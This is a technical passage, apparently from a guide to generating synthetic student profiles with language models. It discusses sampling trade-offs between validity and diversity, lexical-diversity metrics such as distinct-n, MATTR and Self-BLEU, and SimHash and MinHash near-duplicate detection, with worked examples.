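A looser cutoff loses fewer valid texts but lets in more invalid tokens, and the chance of including one compounds over the steps. Suppose that at each of the 50 steps, holding invalid tokens to 1% of those kept means losing 10% of the valid continuations. If 90% of the finished texts are to be valid, at most ten steps can exceed the 1%, since 0.99¹¹ is already below 0.9. The other 40 steps each lose 10%, which leaves at most 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5%, of the valid texts. Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove more generally that if m steps have a trade-off of this kind, then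 at any fixed level of validity, the share of valid texts that a cutoff rule can reach shrinks exponentially as m grows.

The theorem assumes that the sampler chooses evenly among the tokens it keeps. A real sampler follows the model's probabilities, so an invalid token far down the list does less damage than the theorem supposes. (A valid token equally far down hardly ever comes up either.)

The theorem is also about the number of texts, whereas someone building a population cares about the kinds of people in it. With ten valid choices at each of 50 steps, there are 10⁵⁰ valid texts, and 0.5% of them is still far more than anyone needs. The loss matters if it removes every profile of a child who repairs bicycles, but it hardly matters if it removes only some of the ways to say "quiet".

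An experiment with an ideal filter suggests that some of the lost variety is in content. For the first two tokens, the model sampled only from tokens that the judge had found valid, whatever their rank, and then it wrote normally. The researchers compared the results with those of ordinary sampling methods, each at the setting that gave the most variety while keeping at least 80% of outputs valid. They measured variety by the average embedding distance between texts and by Self-BLEU, which scores how many n-grams each text shares with the others.

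| Method | Embedding distance (higher is more varied) | Self-BLEU (lower is more varied) |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal filter for two tokens | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| Top-k | 0.33 | 0.71 |
| Min-p | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| Top-p | 0.25 | 0.86 |
| Temperature only | 0.25 | 0.86 |

Changing just two tokens gave the widest range of meanings, but its wording was only slightly more varied than top-k's. The spread around each average is large, between 0.11 and 0.21, so the ranking is less certain than it looks from the averages alone.

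### A sharp head and a long tail

Even a perfect ordering of tokens would not be enough. Banayeeanzade and colleagues call a model shape-calibrated if it gives each token a probability in proportion to the number of valid continuations that start with it. In the models they examined, a few valid tokens instead took most of the probability, forming a sharp head, and a very long tail mixed rare valid tokens with a great many invalid ones. Typicality bias in the ratings would produce such a head, but they do not determine what caused it.

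To see why a higher temperature makes poor use of such a list, suppose that after "Mia loves" a model gives "art" a probability of 90%, each of 20 other hobbies 0.45%, and each of 10,000 unusable tokens 0.0001%.

| Temperature | "Art" | 20 other hobbies, together | 10,000 unusable tokens, together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 1.5 | 38% | 22% | 40% |
| 2 | 8% | 11% | 81% |

At a temperature of 2, "art" loses nearly all its dominance, but the other hobbies gain almost no probability. Banayeeanzade and colleagues explain that invalid tokens gain the most because there are so many of them.

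In this example all 21 hobbies rank above every unusable token, so a cutoff can remove the unusable tokens and keep every hobby. At a temperature of 2, top-k set to 21 would do this, giving "art" 41% and each other hobby about 3%. Top-p set to 0.9 keeps only "art" at a temperature of 1, but at 1.5 it keeps all the hobbies and about 7,500 unusable tokens. Min-p set to 0.1 keeps only "art" at all three temperatures. Set to 0.01 at a temperature of 2, it keeps exactly the 21 hobbies. Each method has a setting that suits this word, but the sampler has to apply one setting to every word of every profile. After "Mia is in Grade", for example, only 12 numbers make sense, so top-k set to 21 would keep nine unusable tokens.

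Without a cutoff to exclude unlikely tokens, concentrating probability on the top tokens to keep output valid reduces diversity more as the output gets longer. Suppose the v valid tokens rank highest, and each token in the ranking has q times the probability of the one before it. The invalid tokens then have a total probability of about q^v. If v is 10, as for a random digit, and that total must not exceed 1%, q can be at most 0.63. The effective number of digits is then at most 5.6 out of 10, a diversity of 0.56. The limit falls to 0.18 for three digits in a row and 0.003 for ten. Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove a general theorem of this form. The constant factor q is a simplification, although they found that probabilities near the top of real rankings fall roughly like this.

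The researchers also asked for random sequences of two to four digits. Every valid answer is known in advance, so they could calculate the exact probability of each one and didn't need a judge. For a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, longer sequences lost more diversity at the same level of validity. With three digits, a few sequences were orders of magnitude more probable than the rest. Raising the temperature evened out these probabilities somewhat, but it increased the probability of invalid answers more.

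To separate problems of order from problems of shape, the researchers built a cutoff that was given the number of valid tokens at each step, but not which ones they were, and kept that many of the top-ranked tokens. They varied the temperature for this cutoff and for the ordinary methods. When an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was asked to name a random US state, the informed cutoff reached perfect validity and perfect diversity together. The states must therefore have ranked above everything else, and the ordinary methods failed only because none of their settings cut the list where the states ended. With random digits, the informed cutoff often came close to the ideal across four model families. When the digits also had to satisfy a condition on their sum, it fell clearly short, so some invalid digits must have ranked above valid ones.

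The exact tests support the account of shape more firmly than the account of order. The order was mostly correct when the valid answers formed a simple list, but it failed when the parts of an answer had to fit together. It apparently also failed in stories, where the labels depend on the judge. A student profile is probably more like the digits with a condition on their sum than like a list of states, since a child's age, grade and exam plans have to agree.

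### Other signals, and settings that users cannot change

The theorem about cutoffs does not cover a sampler that uses more information than the ranking. Troshin, Mohammed and colleagues (2025) built such a sampler for mathematics in *Control the Temperature*. They found that a high temperature loses accuracy because it selects wrong continuations at certain sensitive positions, so they trained a small classifier to estimate the risk at each token. The sampler takes the most likely token where the risk is high and samples at a high temperature elsewhere. This improved the trade-off between quality and diversity, but they trained the classifier on problems with checkable answers, and a student profile can't be marked right or wrong in the same way.

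Users cannot adjust the sampler on several leading models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the temperature and top-p settings from their requests unless they have switched off the model's reasoning. Some of OpenAI's smaller models allow this, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not. The same guide warns that GPT-6 Astra may use recurring phrases across sessions, and recommends specifying the style in the prompt. Claude Fable 5.1 rejects any temperature or top-p other than the default, according to the documentation of LiteLLM, a tool for sending requests to many companies' models. Anyone who builds a population with a model that doesn't accept these settings has to get variety from the prompts or from processing the profiles afterwards.

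## Measuring variety of wording with distinct-n and related scores

Counting repeated words is the simplest way to check whether a prompt change has made generated profiles more varied. Distinct-n is the number of different n-grams divided by the total number of n-grams, so distinct-1 uses single words and distinct-2 uses pairs of neighbouring words. It takes almost no computation, but its value depends on how the texts are counted and on several factors unrelated to variety.

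### A score for dull chatbots

In *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, Li, Galley and colleagues (2015) tried to stop chatbots from overusing replies such as "I don't know". When they tested a standard model on film dialogue, four stock replies made up 32% of its output. They counted the different words (for distinct-1) and different word pairs (for distinct-2) in all of a system's replies, then divided each count by the total number of words so that a system couldn't score well just by writing long replies. Later work usually divides the count of different pairs by the total number of pairs instead, which matters only for very short texts. The standard model had a distinct-1 of 0.0056. Penalising replies that were likely to follow any message raised it to 0.0184.

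The same paper gives two early reasons to be cautious about distinct-n. On Twitter conversations, an older system built from translation software had nearly twice the distinct-1 of the best new model (0.098 against 0.051), but judges preferred the new model's replies. Li and colleagues also tried another technique that varied the wording but not the meaning, producing replies such as "I haven't a clue" instead of "I don't know".

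### One text at a time, or all of them together

Li and colleagues computed one value for the whole set of replies. It is also possible to compute a value for each text and take the average. If text i has Cᵢ n-grams, Nᵢ of them different, and there are M texts, the two versions are

average: (1/M) Σ Nᵢ/Cᵢ

pooled: N / Σ Cᵢ

where N is the number of different n-grams in all the texts together.

Profile A reads "Mia is a quiet student who loves art but struggles with maths", and profile B is the same except that Leo replaces Mia and music replaces art. Each has 12 words and repeats none, so each has a distinct-1 of 1.0. Together they have 24 words, but only 14 different ones, so their pooled distinct-1 is 14/24, or 0.58. For a thousand copies of A, the average distinct-1 per profile is still 1.0, but the pooled value is 12/12,000, or 0.001.

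The average measures repetition within each profile, so only the pooled score can show that profiles repeat each other. *Can LLMs Simulate Human Behavioral Variability?* (2025) used pooled counts to compare people with simulated participants in a fluency task, in which each participant lists words that begin with a given letter. Even the most varied models produced fewer than half as many different words as the people. An average over participants could have hidden this difference completely, because a list without repeats scores 1.0 even if every participant gives the same list.

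### What else changes the score

Li and colleagues divided by the total number of words to avoid favouring long texts, but this favours short ones, because every extra word raises the total while only new words raise the number of different words. Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, drew sets of 2,000 sentences at various lengths, some from film subtitles and some from an artificial distribution of words. Distinct-1 fell sharply with length in both cases, even though the artificial distribution was the same at every length.

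Differences in text length can reverse a comparison between models. *Mining Large Language Models for Low-Resource Language Data* (2026) compares texts that Gemini and GPT-4o Mini wrote in Hausa and Fongbe, two West African languages. The ratio of different words to all words was between 0.81 and 0.96 for Gemini and between 0.46 and 0.71 for GPT-4o Mini. But Gemini's texts were much shorter, and GPT-4o Mini produced about 3.5 times as many different words overall.

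Pool size matters for the same reason. In ordinary text, the number of different words grows roughly as αL^β, where L is the total number of words and β is below 1 (Heaps' law). Pooled distinct-1 is then roughly αL^(β−1). *Entropy and type-token ratio in gigaword corpora* (2024) confirms this pattern on very large collections. If β were 0.6, ten times as much text would multiply the score by about 0.4, and a million profiles would score about a sixteenth of what a thousand equally varied profiles score. The distinct-1 and distinct-2 values that Jiang and colleagues give for their student profiles are therefore comparable only with values from a pool of similar size.

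One remedy is to draw pools of equal size. *Synthetic Child-Adult Interactions Are Not Developmentally Plausible* (2026) drew ten random samples of 20,000 tokens from each collection of dialogues and averaged their pooled ratios. By this measure, the synthetic dialogues were about as varied as the real ones, though the real ones were more varied for the younger children. Another is to compare whole curves of vocabulary growth. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) found that, as the amount of text increased, vocabulary grew much faster in human writing than in synthetic writing, whichever model had produced it.

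The score also depends on the unit counted. Profile A has 50 letters, 18 of them different, so its distinct-1 is 0.36 in letters and 1.0 in words. A Chinese version, 米娅是个安静的学生，喜欢美术，但数学不好, has 18 characters, 17 of them different, which gives 0.94. It is no more varied than the English profile, but Chinese has thousands of characters in common use and English has only 26 letters. A text of 50,000 English letters therefore cannot score above about 0.0005. Counting words doesn't make languages comparable either. *Detecting Synthetic Political Narratives in Cross-Platform Social Media Discourse* (2026) leaves a Russian-language source out of its comparison because Russian words have many different forms, which inflates the count.

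### Corrections for length

Liu and colleagues replaced the total number of words with a different divisor. Suppose a vocabulary has V words, all equally likely. The chance that C random draws all miss a particular word is ((V − 1)/V)^C, so the expected number of different words is V times 1 minus that chance. Their expectation-adjusted distinct score (EAD) divides the observed number N by this expectation:

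EAD = N / (V[1 − ((V − 1)/V)^C])

Liu and colleagues used a vocabulary size V of 30,522 in their experiments. With that V, the expected number of distinct words for the 24 words of A and B is 23.99, so EAD equals distinct-1 to two decimal places. For 12,000 words, the expected number is only about 9,900, so EAD is higher than distinct-1.

Liu and colleagues tested EAD by asking crowdworkers to rate the diversity of replies from ten dialogue systems, in groups of 15 replies. On everyday conversations, the rank correlation with the ratings was 0.62 for EAD and 0.42 for distinct-1. On film subtitles, the difference was small, with 0.65 for EAD and 0.62 for distinct-1. Ten systems are too few to establish such differences firmly. EAD still fell with length on Twitter messages. Liu and colleagues suggest this may be because the length limit there makes people pack more into a short text.

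EAD is also unsuitable for very large pools. At 100,000 words the expectation is about 29,400, and it cannot exceed 30,522. In larger pools, EAD is practically the share of the vocabulary that appears in the pool. Adding text can only raise it, even if the new profiles are nearly all alike.

Other corrections keep the length of the counted text constant. The moving-average type-token ratio (MATTR) computes distinct-1 in a window of fixed size, slides the window along the text one word at a time, and averages the results. Published window sizes range from 25 words in *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) to 500 in the study of political narratives. Even when all the profiles are joined into one text, MATTR cannot detect copies if the window is no longer than a profile. In a thousand joined copies of A, every 12-word window contains each of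 A's words exactly once, so the score is 1.0. A 24-word window would give 0.5.

The measure of textual lexical diversity (MTLD) keeps the ratio constant and lets the length vary. A program reads the text word by word and updates the ratio of different words to all words. When the ratio falls below a threshold, the program ends the segment and starts a new one. The score is the average segment length. If B follows A in one text, the ratio first falls below 0.72 at the 19th word, where 13 of 19 words are different. According to the documentation of the LexicalRichness software library, the method's creators recommend a threshold between 0.66 and 0.75. The first segment would end at the 18th word with a threshold of 0.75 and at the 22nd with a threshold of 0.66. *Measuring lexical diversity in texts* (2024) examines this problem in writing by learners of English. Indices that reduce all texts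 to one length remove the dependence on length, but their values still depend on the chosen parameter.

Deshpande, Dasgupta and colleagues (2025), in *A Penalty Goes a Long Way*, proposed a penalty for missing a target length. If a text has L words, t of them different, and the target is L_T, their penalty-adjusted type-token ratio (PATTR) is

PATTR = t / (L + |L − L_T|)

If a text is shorter than the target, the denominator is L_T, so the score rises with each word the text hasn't already used. If it is longer, the denominator is 2L − L_T, so each word beyond the target adds 2 to the denominator.

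They tested it on video scripts from seven small and medium-sized models. They picked the highest-scoring script from each group of ten on the same topic and checked whether it was in the shortest quarter of its group.

| Model | Compression ratio | MATTR | PATTR, target 200 | PATTR, target 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 13B | 67% | 38% | 29% | 0.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37% | 20% | 65% | 0.6% |
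| Phi-3 Medium | 44% | 43% | 90% | 21% |

The target evidently determines which lengths the score favours. For the Llama model, the correlation between PATTR and length was −0.42 with a target of 100 words, 0.03 with 275 and 0.91 with 400. This is useful for someone who wants 400-word texts and would otherwise select fragments, but PATTR doesn't measure variety independently of length. *Diverse, not Short* (2025) describes a more neutral method, which uses 800,000 stories to calculate the deciles of scores at each length and then ranks each new text only against others of the same length.

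MATTR, MTLD and PATTR all score one text at a time, as Deshpande and colleagues acknowledge for PATTR. Selecting the scripts with the highest PATTR usually yielded a set whose members overlapped less, but this filter cannot reject copies.

### Scores that compare texts with each other

Self-BLEU measures overlap between texts directly. It is based on BLEU, a machine translation score that measures how much of a text's wording appears in one or more reference texts. BLEU usually takes the shares of the text's 1-grams, 2-grams, 3-grams and 4-grams that occur in the references, multiplies them and takes the fourth root, with a deduction if the text is too short. Zhu, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Texygen*, scored each text in a set against all the others and averaged the results, so a higher value means less variety. For A and B the shares are 10/12, 8/11, 6/10 and 4/9, which gives a Self-BLEU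 of 0.63.

Self-BLEU rises with the size of the set, because each text has more references in which its phrases might occur. The score also depends on the software. *Understanding the Quality-Diversity Trade-off in Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports very large differences between the versions used in published work, and notes that the original code inflates the score by including each text among its own references. Self-BLEU is also slow to compute on large sets, since a million profiles form about 500 billion pairs. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) estimates that Self-BLEU and similar pairwise scores would take 48 to 800 hours on about 50,000 instructions.

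The compression ratio is much faster to compute. All the texts are joined into one file and compressed with gzip, which replaces a repeated string with a short pointer to its previous occurrence. The ratio is the original size divided by the compressed size, so a higher value again means more repetition. But gzip can point back only about 32,000 characters, so if profiles are 1,000 characters long, it can't detect repetition between profiles more than about thirty apart. The order of the profiles therefore affects the score, and a builder who writes all the Grade 3 profiles in one batch should shuffle the profiles before compressing the file.

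A third score, self-repetition, counts how many other texts contain each 4-gram in a given text. It then sums these counts, adds 1 and takes the natural logarithm. The set's score is the average over all texts. For A and B, it is ln 5, or 1.6. For a thousand profiles that differed only in name and hobby, it would be 8.3.

*Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* compares scores on news summaries by six models to find out which ones duplicate each other. The compression ratio correlated strongly with most of the n-gram scores, while Self-BLEU and self-repetition each added information. The paper recommends reporting these three together, always with the length of the texts, because scores for texts of different lengths are not comparable. In one example with almost no difference in length, people wrote texts of about 370 words, either alone or with help from one of two GPT models.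 The compression ratio was 2.90 for those who wrote alone and 2.94 and 3.06 for those who had help, so the people who wrote alone repeated each other least.

### Do personas make the wording more varied?

Developers often try to get varied training data by having a model write prompts or answers from the viewpoints of many invented people. *Measuring Lexical Diversity of Synthetic Data Generated through Fine-Grained Persona Prompting* (Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan, 2025) tests whether this works. One of its scores is the sum of pooled distinct-1 through distinct-4, so the maximum is 4.

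They first compared instructions written by people with instructions that models wrote from personas. The two human collections scored 2.33 and 2.44, and the two synthetic ones scored 2.00 and 1.51. The synthetic collections also did worse on the other four scores, which included compression ratio and self-repetition. The collections were not matched for length, which could account for part of the gap.

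The second experiment used 100 creative-writing prompts and 100 personas from a large public collection. Each persona had a fine version, such as "a PR manager with insights into public relations strategy and press releases for influencers", and a coarse version, "a PR manager". Models answered every prompt with both versions of every persona, and also with no persona. In half the conditions, the prompt included a word limit based on the length of a human answer. Kambhatla and colleagues scored sets of 100 answers, one to each prompt, with randomly assigned personas, and repeated the assignment 100 times. Human answers to the same prompts scored 3.03.

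| Prompt | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-V3, word limit | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.3 70B, word limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 3.15 | 3.32 | 2.87 | 3.08 |
| Coarse persona | 3.23 | 3.37 | 2.85 | 3.09 |
| Fine persona | 3.26 | 3.38 | 2.84 | 3.08 |

Personas raised DeepSeek's score a little, and making them more detailed added almost nothing. Llama's score hardly changed, although its compression ratio improved slightly, from 2.77 to 2.71. Without a word limit, Llama also repeated more 4-grams across answers with personas than without them. Kambhatla and colleagues conclude that personas help larger models in particular, but the evidence for this comes from DeepSeek. In the paper's appendix, the compression ratio improved about twice as much for the 1- and 8-billion-parameter Llama models as for the 70-billion-parameter one.

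The word limit had the largest effect in the table, but shorter answers automatically score higher on these measures, so the models did not necessarily write more inventively. The finding about fine detail is more secure because it holds for both models, with and without the limit. DeepSeek's answers with fine and coarse personas were also similar in content, with an average cosine similarity of 0.79.

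Each set of 100 answers covered 100 different prompts, which forces a good deal of variety whoever is answering. Pooling 100 personas' answers to the same question would be a harder test, and it is the situation that matters most for a simulated survey.

### Eleven scores for 600 personas

Sethi, Salminen and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Writes Personas*, measured the wording of persona descriptions. They used 450 descriptions by GPT-4o and another 150 from five models, 30 from each. They removed the name and common words such as "a" and "and" from each description, reduced the remaining words to their base forms, and computed eleven scores. They left out MTLD because many of the processed texts had only 40 to 50 words.

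For the 450 GPT-4o descriptions, the ratio of distinct words to total words averaged 0.72. In two examples, a farmer's profile that kept repeating "farm" scored 0.59 and a student's profile scored 0.82. All eleven averages fell in the range Sethi and colleagues had set for high diversity, and age, gender and country had almost no effect. The five models differed significantly, with Gemini 1.5 Pro highest overall. Sethi and colleagues conclude that language models can write lexically diverse persona descriptions.

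That is true of each description taken alone. But all eleven scores were computed within descriptions, so 450 copies of the student's profile would have averaged 0.82 and looked better than the real set. Sethi and colleagues also take the small spread of scores between descriptions as a sign of consistent quality, but a set of copies would have zero spread. Removing common words would make a shared skeleton harder to see even in a pooled count, because words like "is", "who" and "but" are part of the skeleton.

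The eleven scores are also not independent evidence, so they were almost guaranteed to agree. LexicalRichness' *Details of Lexical Richness Measures* calculates all of them from the total number of words, w, and the number of different words, t. Two of the scores, t/√w and t/√(2w), differ only by a constant factor. The Maas index, (log w − log t)/(log w)², is the reciprocal of the Dugast index.

### Matching the score to the question

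| Question | Suitable score | What to keep the same |
|---|---|---|
| Does a profile repeat its own words? | Distinct-1 per text, or MATTR | Text length or window |
| Do profiles share words and short phrases? | Pooled distinct-n | Number of words, unit of counting, language |
| Do many profiles contain the same longer phrases? | Self-repetition | Number and length of profiles |
| How much of a typical profile's wording occurs in the others? | Self-BLEU on a sample | Sample size and software |
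| How repetitive is a large corpus overall? | Compression ratio | Corpus size, text length, shuffled order |

Even the pooled scores can be high when every profile follows one template. We can compare A with four other profiles: B, C (shy Ana, who likes drawing), the unrelated D (Tom, who repairs bicycles), and "Omar is a loud boy who hates chess but excels at physics", which follows A's template but shares few of its words.

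| Pair | Pooled distinct-1 | Pooled distinct-2 | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B: same template, mostly the same words | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| A and Omar: same template, mostly different words | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0 |
| A and C: same idea, different template | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0 |
| A and D: unrelated | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0 |

Omar's profile is as different from A as C is when measured by distinct-2 and Self-BLEU. An n-gram counts as repeated only if all its words match, and the template has so many slots for new words that the longest run Omar's profile shares with A is "is a". The other shared words are "who" and "but", which recur in any large pool of English. Larger n makes this worse, since a longer run is more likely to include a slot. If a builder tells the model to use rarer adjectives and hobbies, distinct-n will rise even though the template will not change.

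The two profiles have the same sequence of parts of speech from beginning to end: name, verb, article, adjective, noun and so on. Compressing those sequences instead of the words would expose the repetition. In *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity*, this version of the compression ratio showed more differences between human and model summaries of one news collection than any other score did.

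## Detecting near-copies with SimHash and MinHash

Distinct-n and similar pooled scores give one number for a whole collection, so a builder can't use them to find the profiles to remove. That requires a list of the pairs that are copies or near-copies. Sorting the texts puts exact copies next to each other, but finding near-copies by comparing the full text of all 5 × 10¹¹ pairs in a million profiles would take far too long. SimHash and MinHash reduce each text to a short signature, and a program can estimate how similar two texts are by comparing their signatures.

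### How SimHash turns a text into 64 bits

The method goes back to Charikar (2002), in *Similarity Estimation Techniques from Rounding Algorithms*. Google researchers later applied it to a collection of 8 billion web pages, as Manku, Jain and Das Sarma (2007), in *Detecting Near-Duplicates for Web Crawling*, describe. It has five steps:

1. Split the text into words or n-grams, and give each one a weight, such as the number of times it occurs.
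2. Hash each n-gram to 64 bits. A hash function turns a string into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same string.
3. Start 64 totals at zero. For each n-gram, add its weight to the total at every position where its hash has a 1, and subtract it where the hash has a 0.
4. Write 1 for each positive total and 0 for the others. These 64 bits are the text's fingerprint.
5. Compare two fingerprints by their Hamming distance, the number of positions at which they differ.

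As a four-bit example, suppose "Mia" has the hash 1010, "loves" 0110 and "art" 1100. The totals for "Mia loves art" are +1, +1, +1 and −3, so the fingerprint is 1110. If "music" has the hash 0111, the totals for "Mia loves music" are −1, +1, +3 and −1, so the fingerprint is 0110. The hashes of "art" and "music" differ in three positions, but the fingerprints differ in only one, because the shared words keep the totals in the other two positions on the same side of zero. An ordinary hash of the whole text would give the two sentences unrelated values.

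### What a distance of three bits means

Manku and colleagues count two pages as near-duplicates if their fingerprints differ in at most 3 of 64 bits. We can work out how similar the texts must then be by treating each one as a vector of counts, with one entry for every possible n-gram. At each bit position, the n-grams' hashes form a second vector, made of +1s and −1s. The total at that position is the dot product of the two vectors, and its sign depends on which side of a random plane through the origin the text lies.

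If the angle between two texts' vectors is θ radians, a random plane passes between them with probability θ/π, so a given bit differs with the same probability. This result is exact for the random vectors Charikar uses, which have normally distributed entries. For vectors of +1s and −1s, it is a good approximation when the texts contain many n-grams.

On average, 64θ/π bits differ. Setting this to 3 gives an angle of 0.147 radians and a cosine of about 0.989. But the number of differing bits varies around its average, so the rule doesn't cut off sharply at that cosine.

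| Cosine of the two texts | Average differing bits | Chance of at most 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.9 | 67% |
| 0.95 | 6.5 | 10% |
| 0.90 | 9.2 | 1.3% |
| 0 (no n-gram in common) | 32 | about 2 in 10¹⁵ |

The distance between texts with nothing in common has a standard deviation of 4 bits, so nearly all such pairs differ in 20 to 44 bits. Texts in the same language usually share some n-grams, which slightly lowers their distances.

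To test the rule, Manku and colleagues sampled equal numbers of pairs at every distance from 1 to 10 bits and labelled them by hand. With a limit of 3 bits, about three quarters of the reported pairs were real near-duplicates, and the rule found about three quarters of the near-duplicates in the sample. The second figure leaves out any near-duplicates more than 10 bits apart, because no pairs that far apart were sampled. The researchers were looking for pages that differed only in details such as advertisements or timestamps, which is a stricter criterion than a shared template.

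### MinHash and Jaccard similarity

*On the resemblance and containment of documents* (Broder, 1997) introduced MinHash and proposed treating each document as a set of n-grams. The Jaccard similarity of two sets is the number of members they share divided by the number of distinct members across both. Suppose profile A is "Mia is a quiet student who loves art but struggles with maths", and profile B is the same except that Leo replaces Mia and music replaces art. Each profile has 11 word 2-grams. They share 8 of these and have 14 distinct ones between them, so their Jaccard similarity is 8/14, or 0.57.

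To estimate the Jaccard similarity without comparing the sets, a program hashes every n-gram in each text and keeps only the smallest value. Each of the 14 different 2-grams in A and B is equally likely to have the smallest hash. The two minimums match exactly when that 2-gram is one of the 8 that both profiles contain, so the probability of a match equals the Jaccard similarity.

One match or mismatch gives little information, so the program repeats the comparison with k different hash functions and estimates the similarity as the share of matches. If J is the true similarity, the standard error is √(J(1 − J)/k), which is about 0.06 for A and B with 64 functions. Broder's version instead keeps the several smallest values from a single function. He thought 100 values were reasonable for practical purposes and 200 were more than enough.

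Broder points out that changing one word affects n of the n-grams, so a large n makes the measure very sensitive to small edits. With n = 1, the measure ignores word order. The usual form of MinHash ignores how often an n-gram occurs, unlike SimHash with counts as weights.

### Avoiding 500 billion comparisons

Short signatures make each comparison cheap, but there are still 5 × 10¹¹ of them. Banding cuts the number by dividing the k MinHash values into b bands of r values each. The program files each text under the contents of every band and compares only texts that have at least one whole band in common. Two texts with Jaccard similarity s agree on a given band with probability sʳ, so the chance that they become a candidate pair is

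1 − (1 − sʳ)^b

This rises in an S-shaped curve, steeply around s = (1/b)^(1/r). *SomaliWeb v1* (2026), a collection of Somali web pages, uses 16 bands of 4 values. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a collection of Polish texts from before 1918, uses 8 bands of 8, and *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025), which combines web collections in several languages, uses 14 bands of 8. The formula gives these chances of becoming a candidate pair:

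| Bands × values | At 0.50 | At 0.57 (A and B) | At 0.80 | At 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 4 | 64% | 84% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 8 × 8 | 3% | 9% | 77% | 99% |
| 14 × 8 | 5% | 15% | 92% | over 99.9% |

All three projects set their threshold at 0.80. With 8 bands of 8, nearly a quarter of the pairs exactly at the threshold never become candidates, which is one reason *Wieszcz-XIX* treats its count of duplicates as a lower bound. Using 16 bands of 4 loses almost none of these pairs but produces many candidates well below 0.80. *SomaliWeb v1* removes those by computing the exact Jaccard similarity of each candidate pair, though this check can't recover pairs that banding missed.

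To choose which documents to delete, *Mix, MinHash, and Match* links every pair above the threshold, treats each connected group as one cluster, and keeps a single document from it. This can go wrong when similarity forms a chain. Broder observes that consecutive versions of a paper may be roughly the same while version 100 is far from version 1. In a population where each profile differs from some other by one or two slots, a chain could connect thousands of fairly different profiles, and the rule would delete all but one.

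Searching SimHash fingerprints relies on a similar trick. A program cuts each fingerprint into four 16-bit blocks. If two fingerprints differ in at most 3 bits, at least one block must be identical, because three differences can fall in at most three blocks. The program sorts the fingerprints by each block in turn and compares only those that match on it. For a million random fingerprints, each lookup returns about 16 candidates, but for 8 billion it would return about 262,000. Manku and colleagues therefore also describe a design with 20 tables, in which the matching part is at least 31 bits long and a lookup returns at most 8 candidates on average.

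### Which method is more accurate

Published comparisons disagree about which method is better, partly because they test different things. *Finding Near-Duplicate Web Pages* (Henzinger, 2006) compared them on 1.6 billion pages, with 48 bytes per page for each method. SimHash used single words, and MinHash used word 8-grams. Henzinger set the thresholds so that both would find roughly the same number of correct pairs, and a human evaluator reviewed about 1,900 pairs from each. The evaluator judged 50% of the SimHash pairs correct and 27% clearly wrong, compared with 38% and 53% for MinHash, and could not decide on the rest.

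Most of the errors were pairs of pages from the same website, where SimHash was right 36% of the time and MinHash 34%. For pages on different sites, the figures were 90% and 86%. Pages on one site often share a great deal of standard text. For example, SimHash repeatedly reported pairs from a British business directory that shared about 1,000 words and differed in one to five. Henzinger counted such pairs as errors because the words that differed were the phone number a visitor would want. Someone checking a persona bank for templates would count them as successes, so these precision figures understate how useful either method would be for that purpose.

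The two methods also found mostly different pairs, since only about 4% of the pairs reported by one met the other's threshold. Henzinger therefore combined them, keeping a MinHash pair only if at least 355 of the 384 SimHash bits agreed. Precision rose to 79%, and the combination kept 79% of the correct pairs that MinHash had found when used alone.

Shrivastava and Li (2014) reached the opposite conclusion in *In Defense of MinHash Over SimHash*. They tested both methods on six datasets that recorded only whether each feature was present, and measured how much of a dataset each method had to examine to find an item's nearest neighbours. They defined the true neighbours by cosine similarity, which should have favoured SimHash. MinHash still had to examine less of the data, even after they tried 6,000 combinations of settings for each method.

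These results are compatible. The methods in Henzinger's test used different features as well as different hashes, so the gap may be due as much to using single words rather than 8-grams as to using SimHash rather than MinHash. The equal storage limit also favours SimHash, which makes one comparison per bit, whereas a MinHash value usually takes several bytes. But storage hardly matters for a million profiles, since 64-bit fingerprints take 8 megabytes and 64 MinHash values of 8 bytes each take about 512. MinHash followed by an exact check is therefore probably the better choice at that size.

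Current tools for synthetic data mostly use MinHash. CuratorKIT, a software library by Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues (2026), compares character 3-grams and removes texts above a Jaccard similarity of 0.85 by default. In *From Memorization to Creativity*, Khalid, Ignatov and Timofte (2026) had a model write programs that define neural networks, and rejected any program whose similarity to the training set or to an earlier program from the same round exceeded about 0.9. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a higher threshold of 0.95 on character 7-grams for comparing training samples.

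SimHash and MinHash thresholds are on different scales. Shrivastava and Li show that for two sets of the same size, a cosine of S corresponds to a Jaccard similarity of S/(2 − S). The 3-bit rule for SimHash then corresponds to a Jaccard similarity of about 0.98. A MinHash threshold of 0.90 corresponds to about 7 differing bits, and one of 0.85 to about 8. A population that passes the 3-bit rule may therefore contain many pairs that an ordinary MinHash filter would remove.

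Even at a similarity threshold of 0.90, MinHash flags many more texts than exact matching does. *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) compared the two on 13,197 prompts that people had sent to chatbots. Exact matching flagged 5.8% of them, and MinHash flagged 31.3%.

### Templates below the threshold

The invented profiles from earlier illustrate what these thresholds leave in. The near-copy is the version of A in which Mia "has trouble with maths". The SimHash column uses single words and the formula 64θ/π.

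| Compared with A | Average differing bits | Jaccard similarity of word 2-grams |
|---|---|---|
| Near-copy | 10 | 0.64 |
| B: same template, mostly the same words | 12 | 0.57 |
| Omar: same template, mostly different words | 25 | 0.05 |
| C: same idea, different template | 28 | 0.05 |
| D: unrelated | 30 | 0 |

A and B have a cosine of 0.83, and the chance that their fingerprints differ in at most 3 bits is about 0.1%. Their Jaccard similarity is well below 0.85, and the character 3-grams that CuratorKIT uses raise it only to 48/65, or 0.74, which is still too low. Neither method would normally report the pair, although anyone who read the two profiles together would notice the template at once. Omar's profile is so far from A that no usable threshold would catch it.

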